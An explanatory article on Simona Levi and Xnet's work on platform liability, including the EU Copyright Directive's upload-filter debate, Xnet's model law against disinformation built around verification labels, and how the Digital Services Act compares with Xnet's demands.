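# Simona Levi on platform accountability and the EU Digital Services Act

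## Who Simona Levi is and how EU law treated platforms before the Digital Services Act

Simona Levi is an Italian-born activist who lives in Barcelona and co-founded Xnet, a digital rights organisation that drafts bills and lobbies for them in Spain and Brussels. She argues that the law should regulate those who make money or hold power by spreading information, and should leave the speech of ordinary people alone. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online intermediaries, covers many of the companies she has in mind, and Xnet tried to influence it during the negotiations.

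Levi and others founded the group in 2008 as eXgae. Lawyers for the SGAE, Spain's largest copyright collecting society, thought the name too close to their own and in 2010 demanded that the group give up its web address. The group renamed itself Xnet to avoid a long lawsuit. It first worked on copyright, advising artists on licences and businesses on what to do when the SGAE sued them. Its work has since broadened considerably. The policy texts listed on its site cover net neutrality, data protection, lobbying rules and whistleblowers, and include a whistleblower bill it registered in the Spanish parliament. In the Bankia case, it sued a bailed-out bank's former managers and published leaked emails. In 2018 it began #FakeYou, a research project on disinformation that led to a book and a model law. Xnet belonged to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, until 2023,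 although EDRi's board temporarily suspended it in December 2021.

### The liability exemption

Before the DSA, the main EU law on platforms was the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. According to Busch in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, national law determined what content was illegal and who was liable for it, while the directive only exempted certain services from that liability if they met its conditions.

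Article 14 contained the exemption for hosting services, which include social networks and video sites. A host was not liable for what a user stored with it as long as it did not know that the material was illegal. Once it knew, it kept the exemption only if it acted "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. In practice, someone sends a notice, and from then on the host risks liability. The directive did not harmonise the procedure for such notices, and several member states wrote their own rules. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broader protection, even when they know what they are hosting, with exceptions for federal criminal law and for some intellectual property and sex trafficking claims.

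Article 15 of the directive barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. The exemption depends on this ban, because a host that had to inspect every post would soon know about every illegal one and lose most of its protection. In *Google France v Louis Vuitton* (2010) and *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU Court of Justice also held that a service loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it.

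### Why stricter liability leads to over-removal

Levi's objection to stricter liability is about incentives, and a little arithmetic makes it easier to follow. Suppose a platform receives a notice about a post and cannot tell whether the post is illegal. Let *p* be the probability that it is. If the platform leaves an illegal post online, it may face damages, fines and legal fees; call the expected bill *L*. If it removes a lawful post, it loses *c*, which is perhaps a little advertising income and the goodwill of one user. Leaving the post up costs *pL* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. A platform that looks only at its own costs will therefore remove the post whenever

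*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

With invented figures of 1 euro for *c* and 10,000 euros for *L*, the threshold is about one in ten thousand, so the platform does best to delete even a post that is 99.9 per cent likely to be lawful. It could pay a lawyer to check, but that would cost more than the post is worth to it. The calculation leaves out what the author and readers lose when the post is deleted.

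Stricter liability makes this worse, because higher damages lower the threshold. If the legislator also drops the knowledge condition, the platform has to make the same calculation for every upload, including the great majority that draw no complaint. No staff could read them all, so the platform has to use software.

How much lawful speech platforms remove depends on numbers that are not part of the argument. A platform that deletes too freely will lose users, and *L* is small where nobody sues. Legislators can also raise the other side of the inequality by making wrongful removal more expensive through complaint procedures or penalties.

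The old rules already led to such cases. In October 2006 someone posted a YouTube video denouncing property speculation, with hidden-camera footage from a Barcelona city council office. YouTube removed it at the request of the bank La Caixa, which alleged copyright infringement because one of its branches appeared in the video.

Levi made the argument herself in *Copyright and freedom of expression in the Internet Age* (2018), Barcelona City Council's collection of short statements. She wrote that intermediaries cannot verify whether something is an infringement, so a duty to filter will "frighten the intermediary into refraining from publishing" anything that might cause a dispute. She compared it to blaming car dealers for speeding. The comparison is weaker than her argument, because a dealer has no control over a car after the sale, whereas a platform continues to host a video and may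 earn money from each viewing.

### The Copyright Directive

She was writing about the proposed Copyright Directive, over which Xnet first pressed this point at European level. Xnet's *EU Copyright Reform* (2016) agreed that the rules from 2001, which were older than YouTube and the smartphone, urgently needed updating, but it objected mainly to two articles of the proposal. Article 11 gave press publishers a right to charge for the snippets that accompany links. Article 13 (Article 17 in the final text) concerned platforms that store their users' uploads.

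Xnet's *Carta abierta a la Comisión LIBE* (2016), an open letter to the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, sets out the group's legal case. It is dated September 2016 but cites documents from September 2017. The proposal would have required platforms to block works that right holders had identified to them. A filter that does this compares each upload with stored reference files. It can detect a song or a film clip, but a match does not establish whether the use legally counts as quotation, parody or teaching material. Xnet concluded that lawful uses would disappear along with unlawful ones, and that companies would deliberately block too much to avoid liability. It also feared that governments would later ask for the same filters to be used against dissent.

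The letter also raised the ban on general monitoring. According to Diego Naranjo of EDRi, who also wrote for Barcelona City Council, the Commission and the Parliament's rapporteur, Axel Voss, answered that filters look only for specific files and so involve no general monitoring. Xnet replied that a platform has to inspect every upload to find those files, and it cited two judgments, *Scarlet v SABAM* and *SABAM v Netlog*, in which the Court of Justice had refused to allow general filtering. Both sides described the technology correctly but disagreed about whether a filter's legality should depend on what it searches for or on what it has to search through. Seven governments, including Germany's, asked the Council's lawyers about the legality of filtering.

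Xnet's most distinctive claim was that Article 13 would benefit Google and Facebook, its supposed targets. Xnet argued this in an article for the Spanish magazine Mongolia, which appeared in English as P2P Foundation's *The EU call it copyright, but it is massive Internet censorship* (2018). Xnet wrote that a platform could comply in two ways. It could buy licences for everything and let nobody upload, as Spotify does, but that is expensive even for Spotify. Or it could filter, as Google and Facebook already did. Those two companies would have to do little more than run their filters before publication instead of after it, while a newcomer would first have to build or buy the technology. Xnet put the cost of Google's system at 60 million dollars in the letter and at about 100 million in the article.

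The law professor Maurizio Borghi also argued in The Conversation that the technology giants stood to gain from the directive, and the Columbia Journalism Review reported on a letter whose signatories expected the cost of filtering to fall hardest on smaller services. Google and Facebook were among the leading opponents of the reform, which counts against the claim, but a company may prefer no rule at all and still suffer less from one than its rivals do. The benefit would then be only relative to those rivals, and Xnet was predicting it without figures on market shares.

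Right holders began their case with the weakness of notice and removal. Luis Elías of the publishing group Planeta, writing in the same collection as Levi, said that the owner has to search for copies and complain, the portal takes the copy down, somebody posts it again, and the portal earns money throughout. Javier Díaz de Olarte of CEDRO, which manages reproduction rights for Spanish publishers and authors, thought it unfair that some businesses grew by using other people's work without sharing the proceeds. Pedro Letai, writing for the SGAE, answered the censorship charge by arguing that Spanish law already had exceptions for quotation and parody and that platforms would apply the filters flexibly.

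Elías's complaint is hard to dismiss, because the burden of searching he described is real and the e-Commerce Directive placed it on the owner. Letai's assurance is less convincing, because a platform that is liable for missed infringements but faces almost no penalty for blocking parodies has no reason to be flexible. Naranjo accepted that artists earn very little and that intermediaries may underpay them, but he saw this as a competition problem that competition authorities or compulsory licences at a fair price should solve. His view is close to Levi's own preference for regulating the business rather than the uploads.

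In October 2017 Xnet joined EDRi, the group Liberties and 55 other organisations in an open letter asking for Article 13 to be deleted. Before a vote in the Parliament's legal affairs committee in June 2018, Xnet's *Stop #CensorshipMachines* (2018) asked readers to telephone ten undecided members and gave them a script. Callers were to suit their arguments to the listener, and one suggested argument was that Google already complied and would see its competitors fail. The campaign failed, and on 26 March 2019 the full Parliament passed the directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions, according to Cineuropa's *Los europarlamentarios adoptan la reforma de los derechos de autor* (2019).

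### Article 17 and the 2022 judgment

The final text makes platforms directly liable for infringing uploads and removes the Article 14 exemption for them, but it contains no order to install filters. According to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2022), a platform without a licence can still escape liability if it tried to obtain authorisation and made its best efforts to keep out works about which right holders had supplied the necessary information. It must also remove a work quickly after a properly reasoned notice and do its best to prevent it from being uploaded again.

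Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts about preventing uploads. The Court dismissed the action on 26 April 2022 in *Poland v European Parliament and Council*, but it accepted much of the critics' description. It held that the liability regime limits users' freedom of expression, and that the limitation is lawful because of the safeguards around it. Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish digital rights organisation, lists these safeguards: a proportionality test, a lighter regime for small and new services, mandatory exceptions to copyright, the ban on general monitoring, and a right to complain to the platform and then to an outside body.

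The lighter regime answers part of Xnet's claim about competition, since Xnet's letter had objected that the proposal made no allowance for a company's size. The complaint procedure gives platforms more reason to avoid wrongful removals, in line with the arithmetic above. But it applies only after a removal, so a joke about this week's election may not reappear until next month, when it has lost most of its value.

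Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about what the judgment requires. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, welcomed it in *Copyright Directive* (2022) as a limit on automated filters, reading it to mean that Article 17 stands only where member states prevent the blocking of lawful uploads. Jütte (2022), in *Poland’s challenge to Article 17 CDSM Directive fails before the CJEU*, likewise concluded that national laws must give users sufficient protection against preventive blocking. Germany and Austria had tried to provide this protection by having platforms presume that certain uploads are lawful. The IPKat (2022), a blog on intellectual property law, argued that such presumptions break EU law and that other countries should not copy them.

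Xnet also published a comment on the judgment. It had already opposed Spain's version of the directive. In *Transposition of the Copyright Directive in Spain* (2021), a guest article for EDRi, it complained that the law had passed without a parliamentary debate or any room for amendments. The judgment gives that complaint more weight than it had in 2021, because the Court left the protection of lawful uploads largely to national law.

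The same problem had spread beyond copyright. A German law of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, and Austria passed a similar one. France tried to do the same, but its Constitutional Council struck down the key provisions in June 2020. Busch lists these national laws and the risk of fragmented EU rules among the main reasons the Commission decided to replace the old framework.

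The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 23 April 2022, three days before the judgment on Article 17. The regulation entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

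## The 2020 model law against disinformation: regulating paid and institutional information, not opinion

Xnet had argued against other people's bills in the copyright campaign, but on disinformation it wrote its own, based on earlier research. In *Fake News y Desinformación*, the draft of the #FakeYou book, Levi, Guixaró and colleagues (2019) blamed most systematic disinformation on governments, political parties, media companies and large corporations, and complained that legislators were aiming new laws at internet users instead. Levi coordinated the research with students on a postgraduate course she helped direct at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. In 2020 Xnet turned the recommendations from this research into a model law for legislators to copy, which it summarised in *The fight against disinformation*.

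### The diagnosis in the #FakeYou book

The draft opens with a 1672 proclamation in which Charles II forbade his subjects to spread false news or meddle in affairs of state, in coffee-houses or anywhere else. The proclamation illustrates the draft's claim that fake news is old and that rulers have long used it as an excuse to restrict speech.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the law should "follow the money" and penalise payments for spreading information that nobody has properly checked. They argue that a false story does serious harm only when it reaches a mass audience, which takes money or an institution, and most people have neither. Those who invest in spreading a story also expect profit, votes or influence in return. Levi and colleagues do not claim that ordinary people are more honest than politicians, and they hold that people enjoy information that supports what they already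 believe, whether or not it is plausible.

Much of the evidence consists of case studies. Albizu Rivas (2021), reviewing the book for a Spanish sociology journal, lists Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mexico's 2018 campaign, and the Brazilian election that Jair Bolsonaro won while many false stories circulated on WhatsApp.

Levi retold the Spanish case in *The fight against disinformation*, a commentary for the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The researchers wanted to know what the main parties had spent on communication in the June 2016 general election. Spanish parties are funded mainly by public money, but the accounts gave only a total under "Communication", and both the parties and the Court of Audit cited data protection as a reason for withholding the details. So the researchers studied the parties' Twitter accounts in the period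 before the campaign. They found that all of them had a considerable number of automatic followers, in some cases more than 30 per cent. Levi also cites work by Álvarez Peralta and Franco, and by Badia Masoni, that found a correlation between a media company's income from institutional advertising and a submissive editorial line.

This evidence supports part of the diagnosis. The parties did hide what they spent, and public advertising may well buy favourable coverage, although governments may also advertise in papers that already support them. The automatic followers are weaker evidence, because anybody can buy followers for somebody else's account, and a fake follower makes a party look popular without making a false statement. Levi calls the inflated numbers anecdotal. Case studies of powerful actors also cannot establish what share of all disinformation comes from them.

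Levi and her colleagues also rejected the usual definition of disinformation. In 2018, an expert group advising the European Commission had limited the term to falsehoods that people spread intentionally, to cause public harm or for profit. Levi and her colleagues thought this excused newspapers, because much of the damage comes from media that pass on unchecked statements without meaning to deceive. Their proposed test is therefore whether a publisher checked a claim, regardless of intent.

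Levi and her colleagues object that existing laws single out platforms. They say that Germany's law on social networks led platforms to remove all kinds of content. They wrongly describe it as a law against "false" content; it covers posts that break criminal law. A French law of December 2018 is closer to their ideas. In the three months before a general election, large platforms in France must disclose who paid them to promote content on matters of public interest, and how much they received if the sum exceeds a threshold. A judge can also order measures against misleading claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The French Constitutional Council accepted this power only for manifestly false claims. Levi and her colleagues found it curious that a chapter entitled "Propaganda" imposed no duties on the traditional propagandists.

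### Whom the law would cover

The 2019 recommendations introduced the legal category of "influential informer", which included governments, parties, mass media and corporations. They suggested that a company should qualify if its activities affect more than 10 per cent of the population, then about 4.7 million people in Spain, but did not explain how a regulator should count the people affected. Ordinary citizens and smaller informers would keep their constitutional duty to check what they publish, but would face no penalties beyond the existing law on matters such as defamation.

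In the 2020 summary, Xnet applies the law to institutions, political parties and private bodies with a massive effect on the population. It adds businesses, "including the media, communication companies, celebrities and opinion-makers", and anyone who pays or receives money to make information more visible than it would otherwise have been. The law therefore covers a ministry as an institution, even if its press release costs nothing to distribute, and also covers a private person who pays for reach. It treats everything else as free expression of opinion and does not regulate it.

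Xnet wanted to cover the whole chain of investment because a law that covers only platforms leads them to remove too much content, while the party or company that ordered the false story can move to another channel. Xnet also suspects that governments like regulating only platforms. It says states have always delegated control over speech to private intermediaries, which keep their users in line and get more business freedom in return.

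### Two duties and a label

Everyone the law covers would have to check information before publishing it and let the recipient repeat the check. To allow this, the publisher would attach a label, a table of basic facts about how the information came about. In their article *Against disinformation?*, Levi and the lawyer Miriam Carles compare it to the label on food.

The table would show whether the information has a source, whether the company or party that the article is about paid for it, and whether the writer compared the source with another or merely repeated it. If two sources contradicted each other, the table would also show whether anybody had checked the facts directly.

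The 2019 recommendations were far more demanding. An influential informer would have to:

- give details of every source and compare the information with at least one alternative source;
- classify each source, for example as something a reporter saw or as material that somebody prepared for publication, such as a poll;
- explain why it left out other well-known facts, so as to prevent cherry-picking;
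- check whether the statements it quotes agree with the data;
- have at least one editor or several reviewers go over the text, and rate its reliability.

For sponsored content, the label would also show who promoted it, how much they spent and how they selected their audience. Companies that sell promotion would keep a register of this content, updated monthly, or continuously during election campaigns, and the regulator would publish a searchable version. The authors took a close interest in a United States bill that would have required a similar public record of political advertisements on large platforms. They also wanted parties to publish details of their communication spending all year round. They proposed putting this duty in Spain's transparency act, because changing the party finance law would need a larger parliamentary majority.

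Those who pay for information to go viral and those who take the money would share responsibility for the label's accuracy. This gives a newspaper or platform a reason to question an advertiser before accepting the money. The 2019 text sets fines as a fixed percentage of turnover, which suits a television company but not a ministry or a party, since neither has turnover in the ordinary sense. This is an odd weakness, because Xnet considers parties and institutions the most harmful offenders.

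Like a food label, a news label would inform people without restricting their choice, so a reader could still choose to read a poorly sourced article. But a news label would be harder to check. An inspector can test a biscuit in a laboratory, while the telephone calls and editorial decisions that a news label describes leave few traces in the article. The proposal also goes beyond labelling, because the 2019 recommendations would penalise influential informers for publishing untruthful information that they cannot show they checked.

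### The duty of truthfulness

Critics of such laws usually fear that the state will decide what is true. Xnet answers with a concept from Spanish constitutional law. Article 20 of the Constitution protects the right to communicate "truthful" information, which the Constitutional Court interprets as requiring the person informing the public to have compared the facts with objective data beforehand, even if the information turns out to be wrong. Lawyers call this an obligation of means and not of results. A reporter who checks a story carefully has met it despite getting the story wrong. Printing a rumour does not meet it, even if the rumour later proves correct. The Court also held, in judgments of 1990 and 2000 that Xnet cites, that referring vaguely to unnamed sources is not enough.

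At present this duty matters mainly when somebody sues. A newspaper that damages a person's reputation can defend itself by showing that it took care, and if it cannot, the person's right to honour may prevail. Levi and colleagues regard this as a gap, because existing remedies protect private interests much more than the public. A false story about vaccines, for example, may injure no one's reputation, so nobody has a reason to sue. Their law would make taking care a general duty that a regulator could enforce without an injured party.

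The duty of truthfulness avoids creating an official truth only if the law confines itself to the procedural checks on the list. A regulator can establish whether a second source exists or whether an editor read the text without forming a view on the subject. It must form one to judge whether a politician's statement agrees with "real data" or whether an article omitted an important fact. Even Xnet's question about the rain requires someone with the authority to decide whether it was raining.

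### One false claim in five situations

Suppose somebody invents the claim that a city's tap water makes people infertile.

The model law does not apply to a private user who posts it. She should have checked it first, but she faces no penalty unless she breaks another law, for instance by defaming the director of the water company.

An opposition party then pays a social network to show the claim to young couples in the city. The law applies to both the party and the network. The party must have checked the claim and must attach a label, and the network shares responsibility for what the label contains. The party has met its duty to check if it relied on a laboratory report and compared it with another source, even if the laboratory made a mistake, but relying on the user's post is not enough.

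If a newspaper prints the claim as news beside a supermarket advertisement, the law applies to the newspaper because its business is information, whether or not anyone paid for the article. The supermarket bought space on the page but did nothing to make the claim more visible, so it seems to have no obligations under the law. If a company selling water filters had paid for the article, it would be in the same position as the party, and the label would have to disclose the payment.

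An influencer repeats the claim in a video. If the filter company pays her to do so, the law applies to both of them. If she earns a share of the advertising shown with her videos, nobody has bought extra visibility, because the money comes from people already watching. Xnet's category of opinion-makers would probably still include her, at least if she makes a living this way. It is less clear whether the category covers somebody with 900 followers who earns four euros a month.

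In the last case, the platform's recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and orders what people see, recommends the first user's post. Many people comment on it, so the system shows it to more people, and by the end of the week two million have seen it. The user neither paid nor earned anything, and no party or newspaper was involved, so there is no payer to pursue under the law.

A legislator could extend the duty to verify to whatever the platform recommends, since the platform is a large business and profited from the attention. But it would then have to check its users' posts under threat of a fine, which would lead to the over-removal that Levi wants to prevent. Checking only posts that had passed, say, 100,000 views might keep the number of checks manageable, but a company would still be deciding whether an ordinary person's statement deserves an audience. The 2019 recommendations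 require platforms to publish exactly how their automated systems work. That information could explain why the post spread so far, but nobody would have checked the claim.

Levi and colleagues base their book on the premise that false information reaches a mass audience when somebody invests in it. This case is hard because a recommender system can provide that audience free of charge. A law could instead regulate how the platform designs its system, without judging individual posts, and the DSA moved some way in that direction.

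### Objections

Apart from Maldita.es's view on regulation, the objections that follow come from examining the proposal itself and not from published critics.

Payment is a poor test of what counts as speech. Levi and Carles write that information offered for payment "is no longer a form of freedom of expression". Taken literally, this would remove protection from nearly all professional journalism, including investigations of the parties and companies that Levi blames. It would also remove protection from a residents' association's notice about a public meeting if the association spent 20 euros to promote it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Article 20, which protects truthful information whether or not the person who provides it earns a salary. The proposal doesn't need such a strong claim, because a state can require a business to disclose who paid for an article while accepting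 that the article is protected speech.

Levi replies that she asks journalists only for what their own codes of ethics already require. She returned to the point in a September 2025 text published by Xnet (2025), calling for "verification over suspicion" and remarking that this was invented long ago and is called journalism. Xnet also cites *Stoll v. Switzerland*, in which the European Court of Human Rights stressed the growing importance of monitoring journalistic ethics. The case is an awkward authority for a group that has published leaked emails, because the Court upheld a journalist's fine for publishing a confidential diplomatic document. The importance of monitoring ethics also does not settle whether the state should do it.

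Somebody would have to check the labels, because a dishonest publisher can invent a source as easily as a story, and a false label might make the story more convincing. The 2019 recommendations assign supervision to a regulator, but they also warn that leaving the fight against false news to a few, whether public bodies or companies, puts fundamental rights at risk. The danger is greater here because the regulator would have to fine governments, perhaps including the one that appointed its board. *Desinformación y legislación*, by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, argues that the law can help but cannot solve the whole problem, and that a large public body supervising social networks could not either.

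Xnet hopes readers will do much of the checking. In a Spanish survey of 2,000 people that Levi cites, six in ten believed they could tell true news from false, but 86 per cent failed when tested, and only 5.8 per cent said they compared or verified information. Levi blames the lack of tools, but a lack of interest could explain the results equally well, and Levi and colleagues concede that the people most influenced by false news also verify least. Labels would probably be more useful to rival newspapers, researchers and fact-checkers than to most readers, and that may be enough, since one attentive reader can expose a false label for everyone else.

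The law would burden small media outlets more than large ones. If a label takes 20 minutes, the work is trivial for a story with 500,000 readers, but a local site with 500 readers per story and 15 stories a day would spend five hours a day on labels. A site with one employee could not provide a separate editor. Xnet had made a similar argument about upload filters, which it expected to hurt newcomers more than Google. The 2019 text partly addresses this problem by sparing smaller informers from penalties, and it suggests that the duty could vary with an informer's reach. But it also makes verification compulsory whenever payment is involved, and the 2020 summary lists media businesses without a size limit. The law would need a clear threshold for small publishers.

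Enforcement could also discourage legitimate reporting. Xnet hopes for a "positive chilling effect", meaning that professional publishers will check more carefully. An editor with a well-founded but incomplete story about a minister may feel the same pressure and drop it, since the paper loses little by printing something else and could lose a percentage of its turnover if the regulator finds its checks inadequate. The obligation of means offers some protection to an editor who keeps good records, but keeping them is a problem when a source needs anonymity. The 2019 recommendations allow exceptions for people at risk in the rules on sponsorship and ownership, but not in the list of verification duties, which requires details of every source. Levi has campaigned for whistleblowers for years and would presumably accept such an exception. Under the recommendations, a statement by an influential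 informer can also never count as a source. This would stop newspapers from copying press releases, but since governments are influential informers, it would also cast doubt on official health statistics.

### What became of the proposal

Spain has not adopted the model law. Barrio notes in *La regulación de la desinformación en el derecho digital europeo* (2024) that every Spanish bill on disinformation had failed by then, most recently one from the left-wing party Podemos on the right to truthful information. Xnet published a 104-page English edition of Levi's book, *Fake You* (2024), and announced a free download in *#FakeYou* (2025). In the new edition, Levi still calls for compulsory labels and a "duty of verification" rather than a test of truth.

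Spanish law already contains a small part of this idea. A 2005 act requires the central government's publicity campaigns to be truthful, but it does not cover private companies or the state's own commercial campaigns. Twenty years later, the government drafted a replacement, the Ministry of the Presidency's *Anteproyecto de Ley de publicidad del sector público*, which again describes truthful and neutral information as the purpose of public communication.

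## Xnet's positions during the Digital Services Act negotiations, and what the law adopted

While Xnet was promoting a law to regulate those who pay to spread information, the European Commission was preparing one to regulate the services that distribute it. The Commission opened a public consultation in June 2020. Xnet's *Digital Services Act package* (2020) contains the group's answers to the consultation questionnaire. Xnet filed them on 8 September, the last day and three months before the Commission's bill, but announced them on its website only on 5 March 2021, in *We responded to the public consultation* (2021). EDRi, to which Xnet then belonged, published a guide to the questionnaire, but Xnet wrote its own answers, in Spanish, and repeatedly referred the Commission to #FakeYou.

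### The answers of 2020

Xnet thought several of the questions were biased, including one about whether foreign governments could easily manipulate platforms. It replied that domestic parties and other large local actors do most of the manipulating. It also wrote that platforms were doing too little about disinformation but more than the media and public institutions, since platforms had at least begun to publish archives of political advertisements. Xnet proposed the model law, including the label.

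Xnet considered the e-Commerce Directive's condition of "actual knowledge" too vague. Its most radical proposal was that a host should be liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove something. In the earlier inequality, *L* would then be zero for as long as the legality of a post was in doubt, and the platform would have no legal reason to delete it. This would disadvantage people with valid complaints, such as someone whose former partner has posted intimate photographs of her, who would need a court order before the host had any duty to act. Xnet's remedy was to give the authorities more money and staff, because it believed the state should not privatise the rule of law.

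In another answer, Xnet wanted people without legal training to be able to report a post by giving its address and explaining what was wrong with it. The platform would then compare the facts with the law and decide whether to remove the post, although Xnet elsewhere wanted to leave that kind of judgement to the courts. The two answers are compatible only if a platform has to consider every notice but faces no penalty for deciding wrongly.

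Xnet reported a case it knew directly, in which Instagram and Facebook systematically removed photojournalists' pictures of neo-Nazi demonstrations. The photojournalists had covered the demonstrations to denounce them, but filtering software had apparently classified the pictures as Nazi propaganda. Xnet accepted that software could help detect illegal material, but it opposed any law that would require or encourage automatic removal.

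The Commission held a separate consultation that summer on its European Democracy Action Plan. EU Reporter's *Public consultation* (2020) lists the plan's three themes as elections and political advertising, media freedom and pluralism, and disinformation. Xnet responded with material on #FakeYou, freedom of information and media pluralism.

### The adtech position of May 2021

Adtech is the technology that tracks people online and sells advertising targeted at them. A shop's website may contain code from an advertising company, which recognises a visitor's browser on other sites and builds a profile of her, though she may never have heard of the company. When she later opens a news page, advertisers use the profile to bid in an automated auction to show her an advertisement, and the winner's advertisement appears before the page has finished loading.

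On 6 May 2021 Xnet published *Our position on #adtech*, a list of eight points. The first would make privacy the default, so that people receive personalised advertising only if they choose it and volunteer the data for it. The second would require explicit consent, given through browser settings or something similar. Xnet wanted to end the pop-ups that push visitors into agreeing. The third would abolish third-party tracking and allow advertisers to use only data that people had freely provided. The fifth calls for interoperability rules that let users carry information from one platform to another. These rules would spare users repeated requests for consent but give companies no right to pass the data on.

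Under these rules, a woman who wants to see offers for tents could say so once in her browser. Advertisers could use that preference, but not the fact that she had read articles about divorce.

Browser settings would save people many clicks but would also give more power to the companies that make browsers, and the largest of these, Google, depends on advertising revenue. Banning only third-party tracking would also help Google, along with Facebook, because both learn so much from their own services that they depend less on outside trackers than smaller advertising companies do. Xnet's requirement that people volunteer the data deals with this problem, at least if it excludes what a platform learns by watching its own users. It is less clear whether "liking" a page about camping counts as volunteering an interest in tents.

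In its fourth point, Xnet objected to the tracking of personal data and its use for profiling. "Let's not get confused, the problem is not in personalized advertising," it wrote, arguing that such advertising already existed, since television channels sell it by time slot and magazines by subject.

A month later the Norwegian Consumer Council published *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising*, and a coalition of consumer and civil rights groups asked legislators in Europe and the United States for a general ban. They argued that consent had failed, because the companies that want the data also design the requests for it, and hardly anyone can follow what happens to the data. They also argued that a ban would be easier to enforce than millions of individual consents. They were concerned about manipulation, discrimination and fraud as well as privacy. The advertising industry and the large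 platforms replied that targeting lets small businesses find customers cheaply and pays for free services and journalism.

Xnet's disagreement with the campaign is smaller than its fourth point suggests. Its examples from television and magazines are contextual advertising, which depends on the programme or page and requires no knowledge of the individual. The campaigners wanted to keep this kind of advertising, and Xnet had asked the Commission in 2020 to prohibit tracking by default. They still disagree about whether an adult may hand over data in exchange for more relevant advertisements. Xnet's position respects people who want to do this, but it depends on consent being free, and the record of consent pop-ups supports the campaigners. If the default worked as Xnet intended, few people would probably change it, and the result would be close to a ban.

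Xnet has since become more critical of personalised advertising itself. Xnet's *Ley de Equidad Digital* (2026) lists personalised advertising, addictive design and discriminatory pricing among the manipulative practices that the EU's draft Digital Fairness Act leaves intact.

The last three points return to the model law. Xnet wanted the same rules to apply online and offline, to commercial and political content, and all year instead of only during election campaigns.

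### The final text

When the regulation and its companion law on competition entered into force, Xnet published a comment, "Entra en vigor el Paquete de Servicios Digitales: pros y contras para los derechos" (pros and cons for rights). Xnet's earlier demands can be compared with the law in more detail. A match between a demand and an article of the law is not evidence that Xnet influenced it, because the Commission received almost 3,000 responses and other groups wanted many of the same things.

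Castelló Pastor, a law professor in Valencia, describes the DSA's duties as asymmetric. Some apply to every intermediary. The law adds more for hosting services, then for online platforms, and then for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Articles | Subject | What they regulate | Did the law meet Xnet's demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | General monitoring | Speech | Yes |
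| 14, 17 | Terms and reasons for moderation | A business practice with direct effects on speech | In part |
| 20, 21 | Appeals | A business practice with direct effects on speech | In part |
| 22 | Trusted flaggers | Speech | No |
| 26, 28, 39 | Advertising | A business practice | In part |
| 27, 38 | Recommender systems | A business practice | In part |
| 34, 35 | Systemic risk | Both | In part |
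| 40 | Data access | A business practice | In part |

**Monitoring and liability.** Article 8 of the DSA keeps the ban on general monitoring, as Xnet had asked. Xnet had also warned that hosts might avoid looking for illegal content because finding it would count as knowledge. Article 7 now provides, as Xnet requested, that a host does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it searches voluntarily and in good faith. This also makes voluntary filtering safer for platforms, although Xnet opposes filters.

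The legislators did not adopt the court-order requirement. Under Articles 6 and 16, a notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content if a careful reader could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Hosts therefore still have an incentive to remove too much, although they have a better defence than before in doubtful cases. Xnet had more success with a smaller complaint, that telephone and internet companies obeyed court orders about their customers without telling those customers. Articles 9 and 10 require providers to inform the user, but the authority that issues the order can delay this.

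Article 14 of the DSA requires services to explain in their terms what they restrict and how, including their use of algorithms, and to respect fundamental rights when they enforce those terms. Under Article 17, a host must give the user a statement of reasons whenever it removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account, and must disclose whether software made the decision. These rules provide much of the transparency in moderation that Xnet had asked for. Xnet had also argued that private terms cannot replace the law, but the DSA still allows platforms to prohibit lawful posts.

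Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it doesn't have to accept the decision. These articles make wrongful removals more expensive for platforms. They also create more private bodies that judge speech, a role Xnet had wanted to leave to the courts, although users keep the right to sue.

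Trusted flaggers are organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator chooses them for their expertise and their independence from platforms, and can withdraw the status if their notices are often wrong. The platform still decides what to remove. Police bodies can qualify as trusted flaggers, although Xnet had wanted authorities to contact platforms only through channels laid down by law, with the involvement of the courts. Article 22 lays down a channel but does not involve the courts in it.

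Every advertisement on a platform must now show whose it is, who paid for it and the main criteria used to choose who sees it. Under Article 39, very large platforms must also keep a public archive of advertisements that includes how many people each one reached. These disclosures resemble the label Xnet proposed, but they don't include the sum paid or indicate that anyone checked the content.

The law goes less far on tracking. Article 26 forbids platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. Article 28 forbids ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Only existing data protection law limits other profiling of adults. Both articles apply only to online platforms, so they don't cover the advertising auction on a newspaper's website. Article 25 prohibits manipulative design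 but exempts practices that data protection law already covers, including most consent pop-ups. The DSA does not provide for a browser setting, but the Commission proposed one in November 2025 in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus.

In a related debate about platform design, Levi has criticised treating adults and minors differently. In a Catalan television interview, 3Cat's *El canvi de disseny a xarxes i plataformes*, she asked that the design changes the EU is promoting for minors also cover adults, herself included.

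A later law, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to what Xnet wanted, but only for political advertising. Since October 2025, it has required political advertisements, online and offline, to disclose who paid and how much. Online, political advertisers may target people only with data collected directly from them and with their explicit consent. Xnet had proposed almost the same conditions for all advertising and had objected to treating political advertising separately.

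**Recommender systems.** Xnet asked for the rules of recommender algorithms to be public, in one version for specialists and another for everyone else. Article 27 roughly grants the version for non-specialists by requiring platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria they use to rank content. Regulators can demand more detail, but the public cannot. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed not based on profiling.

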